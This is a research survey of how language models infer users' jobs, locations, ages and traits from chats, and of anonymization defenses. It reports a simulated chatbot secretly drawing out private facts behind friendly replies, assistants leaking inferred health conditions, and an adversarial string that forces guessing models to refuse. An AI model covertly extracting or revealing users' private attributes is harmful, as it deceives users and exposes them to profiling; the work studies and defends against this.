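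In *VIBE-Bench*, published in September 2026, two 8-billion-parameter models named the user's occupation correctly about 65% of the time without a list of options. They scored above 96% on the user's main personality trait and type of vocational interest, which have only five and six possible answers, respectively.

The 65% result is impressive because the models had to name occupations that were new to them, and the full collection covers 876 occupations, about 12 times as many as PEARL's list. But the dialogues were unusually informative about work. GPT-5-mini wrote each one from a card about an invented user that included two descriptions of job duties, and the chatbot in the dialogue asked questions to draw out the details. The test was closer to finding the title for a job description than to inferring a job from a passing remark. It was meant to check that the dialogues contained enough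 information for the benchmark's other tasks.

*VIBE-Bench* also had off-the-shelf models, with no training on the dialogues, summarize what they could tell about a user without being told which attributes to look for. The summaries often included the user's occupation, though the paper doesn't report how often it was correct.

### Chatbots that ask

A chatbot can also steer a conversation to draw out personal facts. Staab and colleagues simulated this in 2023 with a chatbot instructed to be an engaging conversation partner while secretly finding out the user's age, sex and where they lived. In each round, the chatbot privately summarized what it had learned and planned its next message accordingly. It then sent a friendly reply, the only part a user would see.

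An experiment on real people would have raised serious ethical concerns, so GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the users. Each simulated user had an invented profile and instructions not to reveal the private facts in it. Over 224 conversations with 20 users, the chatbot's first guess was right 59.2% of the time. It scored 60.3% on location, 49.6% on age and 67.9% on sex, where a coin toss would score 50%. The chatbot did not try to infer occupation.

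Staab and colleagues describe these results as similar to GPT-4's on the Reddit profiles and take this as a sign that the simulated users were realistic. But the Reddit scores for the same three attributes were much higher, at 86.2%, 78.3% and 97.8%. Even close agreement wouldn't have shown that people would behave like the simulated users. A real person might get bored, lie or become suspicious of the questions. But most people chatting with a friendly program have no instructions to keep their home town secret, and some would say where they live. The simulation showed that an off-the-shelf model could carry out both tasks at once, but its 59.2% is not an estimate of how often this would work on the public.

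### Assistants that give their users away

When an assistant uses its memory of a user to write to other people, it can add revealing cues itself. *InferPriv*, from October 2026, tested this with 10 invented users, 10 sensitive attributes and 10 routine tasks, such as booking a hotel or arranging a company dinner. Another general-purpose model, GPT-5.6 Luna, read only the assistant's message and made up to three guesses about the user.

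The researchers repeated the whole experiment with the sensitive facts removed from the assistant's memory. They subtracted the second result from the first to exclude guesses that would have been right anyway.

When instructed not to overshare, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash named the sensitive attribute in fewer than 1% of cases, but the reading model still found it in 25%, 16% and 16%, respectively. It found the attribute in 27% of cases for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 37% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. These rates overstate the risk from a single message because the researchers had each assistant write five versions and counted a leak if any of them revealed the attribute.

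The cues mostly came from attempts to be helpful. If an assistant asks a hotel for a refrigerator for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast, the person handling the booking may conclude that the guest has diabetes. Asking only whether the room has a refrigerator would meet the same need and reveal much less.

Removing the name of the condition from GPT-6.1 Sol's memory barely changed how often the reading model's first guess was right. The guess was right in 20.6% of cases when the memory contained only indirect evidence, such as a tax record listing insulin and glucose monitors, compared with 21.0% for the original records. The assistant had evidently inferred the condition itself and then acted on that inference.

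The 10 attributes in *InferPriv* concern health, religion and money, so its results don't include a rate for occupation. An assistant might reveal a user's job more readily than these attributes, because fewer people consider a job sensitive and an instruction to protect sensitive information may not cover it.

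## What donated ChatGPT histories reveal, before and after redaction

Reddit posts and invented dialogues only approximate the records that chatbot companies hold. But ChatGPT users can download their whole history, and several research groups have paid people to donate theirs. These collections show how often people disclose personal facts to a chatbot, and what a model can still infer after some of those disclosures are removed.

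Zaman and Garimella recruited donors in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan through Clickworker, a website that offers small paid tasks. The donors uploaded their complete ChatGPT histories and answered a short survey. The inference tests used data from 1,057 donors. Two thirds were men, and more than three quarters were under 35. The researchers revised their paper in November 2026, and summaries of the first version, from May, give higher figures.

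### Disclosures in 1.24 million messages

Zaman and Garimella had Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, read all 1,242,109 donated messages. It found personal information in 428,865 of them (34.5%) and assigned each of those messages the closest of twenty labels. The labels come from *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?* (Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey, 2026), a study of 62,090 chats donated by 668 people.

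| Category | Share of messages with personal information | Share of all messages |
|---|---|---|
| Job and education | 25.1% | 8.7% |
| Lifestyle and habits | 18.7% | 6.5% |
| Mental state, personality, mood | 11.6% | 4.0% |
| Location and mobility | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Wealth, salary | 5.9% | 2.0% |
| Family life and relationships | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Physical health, diagnosis | 3.9% | 1.3% |
| Religion | 3.0% | 1.0% |
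| Ethnicity and citizenship | 2.4% | 0.8% |
| Physical traits | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| Personal identifiers | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| Account credentials | 1.9% | 0.6% |
| Recreational consumption | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Sexual and dating activities | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Political views | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Age | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Mental health | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| Criminal records | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Gender | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Sexual orientation | 0.1% | under 0.1% |

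The job and education category contains about 108,000 messages, or roughly 100 per donor. In one, a user mentions studying for a computer science degree. Zaman and Garimella give no figure for jobs alone, and because so many donors are young, education may make up a large part of the category.

Hobbies have no separate category. The closest is lifestyle and habits, but its published example is a remark about blocking ads in Firefox, so that category's 18.7% can't be used as a rate for hobbies.

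Direct statements of age or gender look very rare in the table, partly because each message could have only one label. A nurse who gives her age while asking about her pay would count once, under whichever category seemed closest.

The kinds of personal information people shared varied by country. Job and education made up 32% of the messages with personal information in Pakistan but 17% in Nigeria, where location was the most common kind, at 19%. Moods and state of mind made up 17% in Brazil and between 5% and 10% in the other countries.

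People's own accounts roughly match the logs on this point. *'AI is from the devil.'* (Zufferey, Gaballah and colleagues, 2025) surveyed chatbot users about the personal data they share. According to the summary in *PrivacySIM* (2026), which tests whether language models can imitate people's privacy choices, the 422 participants said they commonly shared facts about their job or education but rarely shared passwords, criminal records, religion or political views.

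### How generous the count is

The 34.5% figure depends on a broad idea of personal information. Llama assumed that users were asking about themselves and was instructed that every question "could be an implicit disclosure of personal information," so it could count a question about salaries as information about the user's own pay. Under the stricter distinction between disclosure and inference, some of these messages contain only cues, not disclosures. Llama could also report that a message contained no personal information, and it correctly did so for a riddle that began "I am a Bird."

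Zaman and Garimella also describe the counting in two ways. In their results, Llama compares every message with the twenty categories. In their methods, it first flags messages with a separate prompt and then sorts only those. The first description fits the results better, because the separate prompt looks only for users who state their own age, gender, family role, religion or background. If it had selected the messages, age, gender, religion and ethnicity should dominate the table, but together they make up only 7%. This matters for the inference tests because Zaman and Garimella used the separate prompt to clean the logs, which would have removed far less than a third of the messages.

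The median donor first disclosed something 14% of the way into their history, and the mean was 24%. Disclosures then continued at a fairly even rate, with an average of 52% falling in the first half of a history.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the 34.5%. If a person's disclosures fell at random points in the history, a median first disclosure at 14% would suggest four or five disclosures in total, but the average donor had more than 300. Perhaps heavy users account for most of the disclosures, or disclosures come in bursts. The researchers may also have located the first disclosure with the narrow prompt, in which case the 14% would refer only to statements about things like age or religion. The 14% doesn't mean that people reveal nothing about their work before that point.

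### Why other studies give other rates

Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, collected histories from 300 people in the United States, Germany, Italy, France and Spain. They found personal data in 35% of conversations and 22% of turns, where a turn is a user's message and ChatGPT's reply. The rate was higher for conversations because they averaged six turns, and one disclosure was enough to mark the whole conversation. The 35% is not directly comparable to Zaman and Garimella's 34.5%, which is a share of messages.

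Even 22% and 34.5% aren't directly comparable. Karnam and colleagues had GPT-4o look for personal data as European law defines it, including names, contact details and economic circumstances, along with sensitive data such as health and religion. They apparently didn't instruct it to treat any question as a possible implicit disclosure. Their participants had also used ChatGPT for at least 90 days and had at least 100 conversations, so they were more committed than the average user.

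Two of the researchers labeled a sample of 262 turns by hand, with a third settling disagreements, and GPT-4o agreed with their labels 79% of the time. If 22% of the sampled turns contained personal data, a program that never reported any would have been right 78% of the time. The check may also have required GPT-4o to name the right kind of data, which is harder than detecting its presence, but the 22% is still best treated as a rough estimate.

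The donors disclosed the most when the subject called for it, and more than half of their conversations about job searches, email drafting or mental health contained personal data. An assistant needs to know something about an applicant's career to write a cover letter, so conversations about job searches are an especially good source for someone who wants to know a user's job.

The share of participants who revealed something personal also rose over time, from between 60% and 70% early on to over 90% after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Some of the increase could reflect heavier use, since people who write more have more chances to reveal something at least once.

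Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, studied the same 1,057 donors as Zaman and Garimella and found personal health information in 21.3% of 179,057 conversations. In Zaman and Garimella's table, physical and mental health together make up only 1.8% of messages. The histories are largely the same, so the difference comes from how health information was counted. Zaman and Hoque counted a whole conversation if one message was relevant, and these conversations averaged six messages. They also defined health information much more broadly. About two thirds of the 21.3% were notes on diet, exercise or sleep, or an age, gender or occupation mentioned while asking a health question. Most of these messages would fall under lifestyle, age or job in Zaman and Garimella's twenty categories.

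Zaman and Hoque classed 3.6% of conversations as posing a high or extreme privacy risk, for example because users named a hospital or described a stigmatized condition. These conversations are probably closer to what most people would call revealing medical information.

| Study | Unit | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zaman and Garimella | Message | Any of twenty categories, including implied information | 34.5% |
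| Karnam and colleagues | Turn | Personal data as European law defines it | 22% |
| Karnam and colleagues | Conversation | At least one turn with such data | 35% |
| Zaman and Hoque | Conversation | Health information, broadly defined | 21.3% |
| Zaman and Hoque | Conversation | Health information with a high or extreme privacy risk | 3.6% |

### Guessing country, gender and age

For the inference tests, Zaman and Garimella removed the messages that the narrow prompt had flagged. They then had the same Llama model read the rest of each history, explain its reasoning in two or three sentences, and guess the user's country, gender and age bracket. The model chose between two genders and four age brackets, but had to name the country without a list of options. It received no labeled examples.

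The researchers compared the guesses with those of two simpler methods. One always gave the most common answer, and the other was a conventional classifier trained on labeled donors, using word frequencies, writing style and topics. The table gives weighted F1 and accuracy.

| | Country | Gender | Age bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, weighted F1 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Trained classifier, weighted F1 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
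| Most common answer, weighted F1 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| Llama, accuracy | 81% | 76% | 52% |
| Most common answer, accuracy | 43% | 66% | 40% |

Country was by far the easiest to infer. For gender, the model was right 10 percentage points more often than if it had guessed "man" for everyone. For age, it barely beat the trained classifier and put nearly half of the donors in the wrong bracket.

The weighted F1 for country slightly overstates the model's performance. When the model placed a Pakistani user in the United States, the error lowered Pakistan's recall but didn't lower any scored country's precision, because the United States wasn't one of the four scored countries. By accuracy, which counts all errors equally, the model placed 857 of the 1,057 donors correctly.

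Given only the first 5% of each history, the model reached a weighted F1 of 0.70 for country and 0.71 for gender. By then it had made about three quarters of its eventual gain over always guessing the most common answer. The median donor had 427 messages by Zaman and Hoque's count, so 5% is about 21 messages.

Zaman and Garimella also report that the model needed a median of only 5% of a user's history to reach a stable correct guess for gender and for country. This was the smallest amount they tested, and the figure excludes users for whom the model never settled on the right answer. For age, the median was 70%.

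More text did not always make the model more accurate. It identified 94% of the Brazilians from the first quarter of their histories but only 81% from the whole. Its accuracy at guessing age was 52% with the first 60% of the messages, 43% with 65%, and 53% with 70%. Adding 5% of the messages can't plausibly change accuracy that much, so small differences between these stages are probably noise.

Llama 3.3 is also two years old, and the leading models have improved a great deal since then. Zaman and Garimella tried four open-weight models on samples of 100 guesses. The largest did best, placing 83% of users in the right country, compared with 68% for the smallest. A current frontier model would probably do better, unless it refused the task.

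### Stereotypes in the errors

Zaman and Garimella read 600 of the model's explanations and found that it often treated questions about programming, Linux or finance as signs that the user was a man. It identified 89% of the men correctly but only 50% of the women. It labeled 165 of the 360 women (46%) as men and gave no usable answer for most of the others it failed to identify. It labeled only 56 of the 697 men as women.

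The model also cited advanced technical skills, or fluent English without local slang, as reasons for placing Nigerians and Pakistanis in the United States or the United Kingdom. It named a country outside the four in 124 cases, and in 113 of them it chose one of those two. It correctly placed only 53% of the Pakistanis and 75% of the Nigerians.

The model's errors in guessing people's countries were partly a bias toward the West and partly a confusion between similar countries. In their discussion, Zaman and Garimella write that it took about half of the Pakistanis and a quarter of the Nigerians for Americans or Britons, but their own counts rule this out. The model got about 140 people from those two countries wrong and gave only 113 American or British answers in total. Their precision figure for India implies that it also called about 60 people from the other three countries Indian. Many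 of these must have been Pakistanis, whose questions may well resemble those of Indians.

The model didn't correctly identify any of the 59 people aged 45 or over. It tended to treat an interest in modern software as a sign of youth, even for older users discussing 3D modeling. Since the donors were crowd workers who use ChatGPT, an interest in software is weak evidence of their age.

A language model's explanation doesn't always give the real reason for its answer, so the 600 explanations are weaker evidence than the error counts, though the two are consistent. The errors resemble CHARM's link between guitars and baristas, except that here the model inferred people's gender, age and country from signs of their work. It was most often wrong about people whose work didn't match the stereotype.

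Zaman and Garimella argue that this causes two opposite harms. A young male programmer loses his privacy within a few dozen messages, while a female programmer may get a false profile that affects the advertisements or opportunities she sees. A wrong guess hides the truth from whoever holds the logs, but she cannot know that they have guessed, or correct the mistake.

### Chats compared with searches

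For 212 of the Indian donors, Zaman and Garimella also had Google searches, YouTube searches and YouTube viewing histories. They gave Llama one source at a time and asked it to infer six attributes. The table shows the weighted F1 scores.

| Source | Age | Gender | Religion | Education | Income | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Google searches | 0.44 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
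| YouTube searches | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| YouTube viewing | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.29 |

ChatGPT histories gave the best results for age, education and voting, while search histories gave the best results for gender, religion and income. YouTube searches often named prayers or rituals, which made religion easy to guess. Chats contain more about a person's circumstances, but each search is short and direct. The model generally needed a smaller share of a search history than of a chat log to settle on a person's gender.

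The leads are mostly small. With only 212 people, the 0.05 gap in education scores between ChatGPT and Google searches could be chance, and the gender scores are nearly equal. The gender scores are also less impressive because 174 of the 212 people were men, so guessing "man" every time would score 0.74. From the chat logs, the model recognized only 53% of the women.

Education is the closest of these attributes to profession, and chats were the best source for guessing education. This fits the large share of disclosures that concern jobs and studies, but it's only indirect evidence that chats would also be the best source for guessing a profession. ChatGPT histories aren't uniquely revealing, since Google has long been able to draw similar conclusions from searches.

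### Personality

Cögendez and colleagues tested whether a language model could predict personality from chats. Donors in the United States and Britain supplied 62,090 chats and took a standard personality test. The researchers then trained RoBERTa, a language model closely related to BERT, to use the chats to predict each donor's level, out of three, on each of five traits.

The predictions were better than chance in several cases but not all. The best example in the paper's summary is extraversion, where accuracy on chats about relationships and personal reflection was 44% higher than the baseline. This is a relative improvement, so if the baseline were one in three, for example, accuracy would be 48%.

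Desmarais (2026) reports a top accuracy of 61% in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, a news report on the work. Agreeableness and emotional stability were the easiest traits to predict, and conscientiousness was the hardest. Longer histories gave better results. Desmarais also reports that the researchers think the risk to any one person is small, but that the same predictions could help target propaganda at large groups.

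These results are weaker than those for country, as expected, since a chat rarely contains an unambiguous sign of conscientiousness. RoBERTa is also a small model from 2019, so a current model might do better. Unlike Llama in the country test, RoBERTa had to be trained on labeled people.

### How clean the filtered logs were

Zaman and Garimella conclude that redaction removes what users say about themselves but not what a model assumes about them. This follows from the country score only if the logs contained no plain statements of where users lived, which is doubtful.

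The narrow prompt included an instruction to flag phrases like "As an Indian," but no rule about places, so a message such as "find me a dentist in Lahore" would probably not be flagged. A separate program detected place names, but only in English, and according to the methods section the researchers used its results only to check the data. The place names may therefore have stayed in the text given to Llama.

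Other descriptions of the data conflict with this. In their discussion, Zaman and Garimella mention filtering names during cleaning. Zaman and Hoque, describing the same donation, write that software replaced names and locations with neutral markers as soon as the files arrived. If so, the country score is more impressive. The three accounts can't all be complete, and the score can't be interpreted confidently until the researchers clarify which text the model received.

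Language can reveal a user's country even after place names are removed. Most of the Brazilians presumably wrote in Portuguese, and Zaman and Garimella acknowledge that this revealed where they were from. Portuguese is not a main language in any of the other three countries, so identifying the Brazilians took little more than recognizing the language, which a person reading the logs could have done as well. Local currencies, exams and government offices can also reveal a country, and the narrow prompt doesn't cover any of these clues.

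Grammar can reveal gender too. In Portuguese, women say "obrigada" for "thank you" and men say "obrigado", and Hindi verbs often agree with the speaker's gender. How much this helped the model is unknown.

Zaman and Garimella defend the design by pointing out that the same model, Llama, did both the filtering and the guessing. It guessed only from messages it had already passed as safe, so a stronger guesser wasn't picking up what a weaker filter had missed. But the guesser could use anything in the whole history, while the filter judged one message at a time against a short list of rules and could pass a message that named the user's city.

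The experiment shows that removing statements like "I'm a 25-year-old woman" leaves plenty of information in a log, but not how well a model would do if someone also removed place names, currencies and institutions and translated everything into English. The gender and age tests depend less on place names and are better evidence of inference from cues, but their scores were much closer to those of the simple methods.

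### Jobs and hobbies: often disclosed, never tested

Job and education was the largest category of disclosures, but Zaman and Garimella didn't try to infer professions or hobbies. Their general survey recorded only age, gender and country, so they had no correct answers to check such guesses against.

The filtered logs would also have been unsuitable for testing inference, because the narrow prompt had no rule about work and would have left in sentences like "I work as a nurse." A fair test on chat logs would first have to delete such explicit statements, as the CHARM team did.

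No published study seems to have measured how often a model can infer people's professions or hobbies from their real chatbot logs, though several come close.

In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool that extracts facts from a person's ChatGPT history and draws conclusions the person never stated, in six categories that include identity and interests. Eighteen regular users each chose six conclusions about themselves, and the tool added the six it ranked most sensitive among the rest. Users rated 215 conclusions and judged 166 (77%) accurate.

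Monteiro and colleagues give this figure for all six categories together. It isn't comparable to accuracy on a list of 71 professions, because people can agree with a plausible statement about themselves, such as feeling pressure at work, more easily than a program can name the right job. The users also rated conclusions that had caught their eye or were sensitive, not a random sample.

One error arose because a participant had pasted a job description into ChatGPT while applying for the job, and the tool mistook a detail in it for a fact about the participant. Reddit users mostly write their own posts, but people paste all sorts of text into chatbots, including other people's CVs and emails. A program that infers professions from chat logs would have to distinguish pasted text from the user's own words.

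*Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* does test how well a model can infer occupation, but its 240 conversations were artificial. A Claude model played people whose details came from a US health survey, and was told to treat personal information as private. GPT-5.4 read the conversations and found evidence of an occupation in 108 of them. Its first guess was right for 64.8% of those (29% of all 240), and one of its three guesses was right for 80.6%.

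The researchers chose artificial conversations because real ones would have required sensitive facts about real people, and publishing them would have created new privacy risks. They also ran GPT-5.4 on transcripts of real counseling sessions, where it found evidence of an occupation 26% of the time, compared with 45% in the artificial conversations. They couldn't check its guesses because nobody had recorded the clients' actual jobs.

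*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) tried to guess the occupations of 49 real participants from the kinds of AI agents they used. Its premise is that someone watching a person's network traffic could identify the agents without reading the conversation. Most of its test users were simulated, with 3,306 invented profiles across 551 occupations.

A company or a thief with a complete chat log would often not need to infer the user's job. Even if only a fraction of the messages that Zaman and Garimella counted state the user's own profession, one such message is enough. The 26% from the counseling transcripts refers to a single session, while the median donor in Zaman and Hoque's study had 75 conversations. Many of those were probably about other things, but a long history probably contains some evidence of most people's work. Inference still needs to be tested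 on users who avoid mentioning a job or whose logs have had every mention removed.

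## Rewriting messages to prevent inference

Chatbot users can take personal information out of a message before they send it. The company that runs the chatbot can do so only afterward, when it stores or shares the log. Both face the same choices about what to remove, as an invented message from a nurse shows:

"I'm Maria Lopez, and I work as a nurse at St. Anne's in Leeds. My patient is due her enoxaparin at ten, but her platelets have dropped to 90. Should I hold the dose until the ward round?"

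(Enoxaparin is a blood thinner, and platelets are the blood cells that help form clots.)

The simplest step is to use software to replace names such as "Maria Lopez", "St. Anne's" and "Leeds" with placeholders. This makes it harder to identify the writer, but a sentence such as "I work as a nurse" still reveals their profession.

The next step is to remove explicit assertions, which here means deleting the first sentence. The remaining text still mentions a patient, a dose the writer could withhold and a ward round, so most readers would conclude that the writer is a nurse.

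A full rewrite also changes the cues. The rewritten question "Is it safe to have a blood thinner when your platelets are low?" could come from almost anyone, but it looks like a patient's question, so a chatbot may just advise the writer to call a doctor.

### Masking with a commercial tool

The researchers who ran the 2023 Reddit experiment also tested a commercial anonymizer, Microsoft's Azure Language Service. They set it to mask names, places, organizations, events, dates, ages and numbers, along with words for types of people, such as "husband". They then gave the masked comments to GPT-4, whose accuracy at inferring location fell only from about 86% to 55%, even though the tool had masked every place name it detected.

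The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on the five attributes the tool covered (location, age, occupation, place of birth and income), grouped by how hard the researchers found each one to infer. The numbers of labels are derived from their published counts.

| Difficulty | Labels | Original text | Masked text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 187 | 85% | 44% |
| 2 | 174 | 78% | 59% |
| 3 | 95 | 78% | 64% |
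| 4 | 38 | 84% | 53% |
| 5 | 13 | 69% | 62% |

Masking worked best at the easiest level, where writers had mostly stated the fact outright. It did much less at levels 2 and 3, where they had usually only implied it. Level 4 is an exception because those cases often depended on looking up one name, such as a local event, which the tool could mask. The drop at level 5 is a single answer.

*Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024), by the same team, discusses a comment that shows why masking fails. The comment contains no place name to mask, but its writer recalls walking over to see the "left shark thing" live after final exams. The phrase refers to a dancer in the 2015 Super Bowl halftime show, which took place in Glendale, Arizona.

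Later tests differ on how well the same tool hides occupations. *GRASP* (Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh, 2026) found that it lowered a model's accuracy only from 58% to 54% on comments by invented people. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a drop from 57% to 35% on Reddit-style questions and answers. Some of the difference probably comes from the texts, since masking can work better where writers name their job.

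### What users notice and how they rewrite

Before users can rewrite a message to prevent inference, they have to notice what in it reveals personal information. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) tested whether 240 people in the United States could do this. Each participant read four short texts from SynthPAI and rated how likely a language model was to infer each of eight attributes. Only one attribute was inferable from each text. Two of the five ratings counted as noticing it, so random answers would have been right 40% of the time.

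Participants noticed the inferable attribute 48% of the time on average. They did best on location, at up to 67%, and worst on occupation, at 21%, which is about half the chance level. So when a text revealed the writer's occupation, participants tended to believe it didn't, and they most often thought it revealed the writer's age.

The researchers then told participants which attribute a model had inferred and asked them to rewrite the text to prevent that inference. A rewrite succeeded if a language model could no longer infer the attribute. Participants succeeded 28% of the time, while ChatGPT succeeded 50% of the time with a simple prompt.

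Wang and colleagues also tested Rescriber, a browser extension for ChatGPT that Zhou, Wu and colleagues developed (*Rescriber*, 2024). It highlights personal information in a message before the user sends it. The user can replace a detail with a placeholder, such as "[NAME1]" for "Alex", or with something more general, such as "near Central Park" for a street address. When ChatGPT's answer contains a placeholder, the extension shows the user the original detail instead.

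Replacing details succeeded in 24% of cases and generalizing them in 12%. These rates cover only the 78% of texts in which Rescriber found any personal information, and they match 6 and 3 successes in 25 texts. Counting the other seven texts as failures would lower the rates to 19% and 9%. The test was also somewhat unfair to Rescriber, which is designed to catch disclosures, because these texts mostly revealed personal information through cues.

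In one text, a taxi driver writes that people "respected me driving them around more" after turning 30. One participant changed this to giving people rides, which still hinted at the driver's job, while ChatGPT removed the hint by changing it to "interacting with them".

The researchers sorted 124 of the participants' rewrites by strategy. They had tried to pick equal numbers of successes and failures, so the success rates are useful only for comparing strategies. Rewording was the most common strategy and the least successful, at 37%. Deleting words worked in 63% of cases, generalizing in 67% and making the text vaguer in 71%, although only 14 rewrites used the last strategy.

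Rewrites usually scored above 0.9 out of 1 on an embedding-based measure of how much of the original meaning they kept, but the measure seems too lenient. Even the lowest-scoring rewrites in the study were above 0.8. One participant turned a complaint that every hidden spot downtown was already on Instagram into "People on social media know a lot of places," which hid the writer's age but lost most of the original meaning.

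### Rewriting until another model can't guess

In adversarial anonymization, a method from Staab and colleagues, one language model guesses the writer's attributes and explains which parts of the text led to each guess. A second model then rewrites those parts. The models repeat this until the first can't infer anything or they reach a fixed number of rounds.

In the nurse's message, the first model might identify "nurse" and "St. Anne's" in the first round, then "hold the dose" and "ward round" in the second. Each later round removes cues that became important only because the more obvious ones were gone.

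Staab and colleagues tested the method on 426 of the Reddit profiles from 2023. GPT-4 inferred 87% of the attributes from the original text, 66% after masking with Azure, and 42% after five rounds of rewriting by GPT-4. When GPT-4 rewrote the text without the explanations, the result was about 10 points worse.

GPT-4 was both the rewriter and the final guesser in this test, so it may have missed the same cues twice. When the researchers tried other models as guessers, they found that GPT-4 had overestimated its protection by about 4 points in the last round. Some correct guesses were also unavoidable. If someone writes about shades of lipstick, a model will guess that the writer is a woman even without other evidence.

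Fifty people rated a sample of the rewritten texts on scales converted to 0 to 1. GPT-4's versions scored 0.89 for readability and 0.73 for keeping the meaning, compared with 0.38 and 0.47 for Azure's, which replaced text with asterisks. GPT-4's meaning score fell from 0.79 after one round of rewriting to 0.67 after three.

Staab and colleagues show results for occupation only in charts, but Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh give numbers for newer models. They used 723 comments by invented people and a harder set of 500 texts that convey personal facts through the story rather than through single words. Another model, GLM-5, inferred the attributes and rated from 0 to 1 how much of the meaning survived rewriting.

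| Rewriter | Occupation guessed, ordinary set | Meaning kept | Occupation guessed, harder set | Meaning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 1.00 | 62% | 1.00 |
| Azure masking | 54% | 0.94 | 57% | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16% | 0.75 | 29% | 0.72 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17% | 0.76 | 27% | 0.68 |
| SEAL | 7% | 0.60 | 21% | 0.57 |
| GRASP | 7% | 0.61 | 17% | 0.48 |

Gemini and Claude followed the method of Staab and colleagues. SEAL and GRASP are models with 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a user's own computer. SEAL learned from GPT-4o's rewrites. GRASP started the same way and was then trained by trial and error, with a reward for rewrites that left a copy of the model unable to make confident guesses.

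When the reward penalized only correct guesses, GRASP learned to disguise cues just enough to mislead its own guesser, but GLM-5 could often still work them out. GRASP could also earn a high reward by deleting nearly everything, so the researchers required each rewrite to have at least half as many words as the original.

The final reward gave nine times as much weight to privacy as to the quality of the text, and the results reflect this. Given the comment "rent eats up most of my paycheck these days", GRASP wrote "It can be expensive to pay for a place to live." The new sentence no longer suggests a low income, which Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh present as a success, but it is also no longer about the writer, so a chatbot asked for help with a budget couldn't do much with it.

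### Word-level rewriting and forced refusals

In *Stop Tracking Me!*, Yan and colleagues combine two defenses. One of them, TRACE, gives the rewriting model more detailed guidance. It uses a small language model's attention weights to list the 10 or 30 words that matter most to a guess, and has another model write out each reasoning step from the clues to the guess. The rewriter then changes the text so that those steps no longer hold.

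With the old model Llama 2 13B guessing, TRACE cut occupation accuracy from 51% to 17%, or about 8 correct answers out of 47. Across all attributes in the new Reddit posts, TRACE cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 79% to 30%, while adversarial anonymization cut it to 41%, a difference of about eight answers. The two methods were nearly tied on the synthetic examples from 2023 when GPT-4o did the rewriting. TRACE scored 87 out of 100 for the quality of the rewritten text, and adversarial anonymization scored 88.

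The second defense, RPS, adds a short string of text to the unchanged message. A search program keeps replacing random pieces of the string until the guessing model begins its reply with a refusal such as "I cannot". This reduced Llama 2 13B's accuracy at guessing occupations to 0% and preserved almost all of the message's meaning.

RPS protects only against a program that reads the added string and reacts to it as planned. A person reading the message would still notice the cues. When GPT-4o first removed suspicious text from the messages, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 0% to 34%, compared with 57% for the original text. The search also requires the guesser's internal probabilities, so Yan and colleagues couldn't run it on GPT-4o or Gemini.

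The defense is meant for text that people post online and that others may use to profile them. Adding the same string to a chatbot message might make the chatbot refuse to help, but the study didn't test this.

### When the chatbot needs to know the job

If the nurse removed every sign of her job from her question about enoxaparin, she could get an answer meant for a patient. Her job lets the chatbot infer that she can understand clinical detail and that she is the one giving the dose. Removing those signs from a request for a recipe or a travel plan would not make the answer worse.

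Most of these studies measure how closely the rewritten text matches the original, not how good the answers are. Rescriber's evaluation came closer to measuring answer quality, because 12 ChatGPT users tried the tool on their own prompts and judged the answers. They felt it protected them without making the answers worse, but 12 people are too few to show how often removing a mention of someone's job would harm an answer.

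Placeholders suit names because the answer seldom depends on a name. Writing "I work as a [JOB]" would remove the fact the chatbot needs, and a false job could lead to a wrong answer. *LLMs as Linguistic Chameleons* (2026) describes several other methods that replace details and restore them later, and notes that they all assume the model can answer accurately only if the altered text stays close in meaning to the original.

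Generalizing is a compromise. "I'm a health worker" removes some information and would probably still get the nurse a clinical answer. But nurses are the largest group of health workers, so "nurse" would remain the best guess, and the mention of holding a dose would make it more likely. Generalizing protects more when the job is rare. "I work in health care" reveals much less about a perfusionist, who runs the heart-lung machine during surgery, than about a nurse.

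Shen and colleagues try to decide fact by fact what to keep. Their system first identifies the purpose of a message and the cues that point to each attribute. It then keeps or generalizes the cues that serve the purpose and removes the others. For the nurse, it should drop the hospital and the city and keep some version of her job.

On the Reddit-style questions and answers, the system lowered the accuracy of occupation guesses from 57% to 20%, compared with 23% for adversarial anonymization, and kept more of the meaning (0.96 against 0.83). On the SynthPAI comments, it again kept more of the meaning (0.98 against 0.85), but a model could still guess 34% of the occupations, compared with 13% after adversarial anonymization. There was still a trade-off between privacy and meaning, though it was milder than with the other methods.

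The third option is to process messages on the user's own device. If the nurse has GPT-4 or Gemini rewrite her question, the company behind that model receives the original, so this doesn't help if she wants to hide her job from AI companies. A local rewriter such as GRASP avoids this. On one graphics card, it rewrote a text in 0.64 seconds, but a full round, including guessing the attributes, took 13.8 seconds, so five rounds would take more than a minute per message. Rescriber can also run on a local model, Llama 3 8B. The local version missed more personal details than one using GPT-4o, although the 12 users liked the two about equally.

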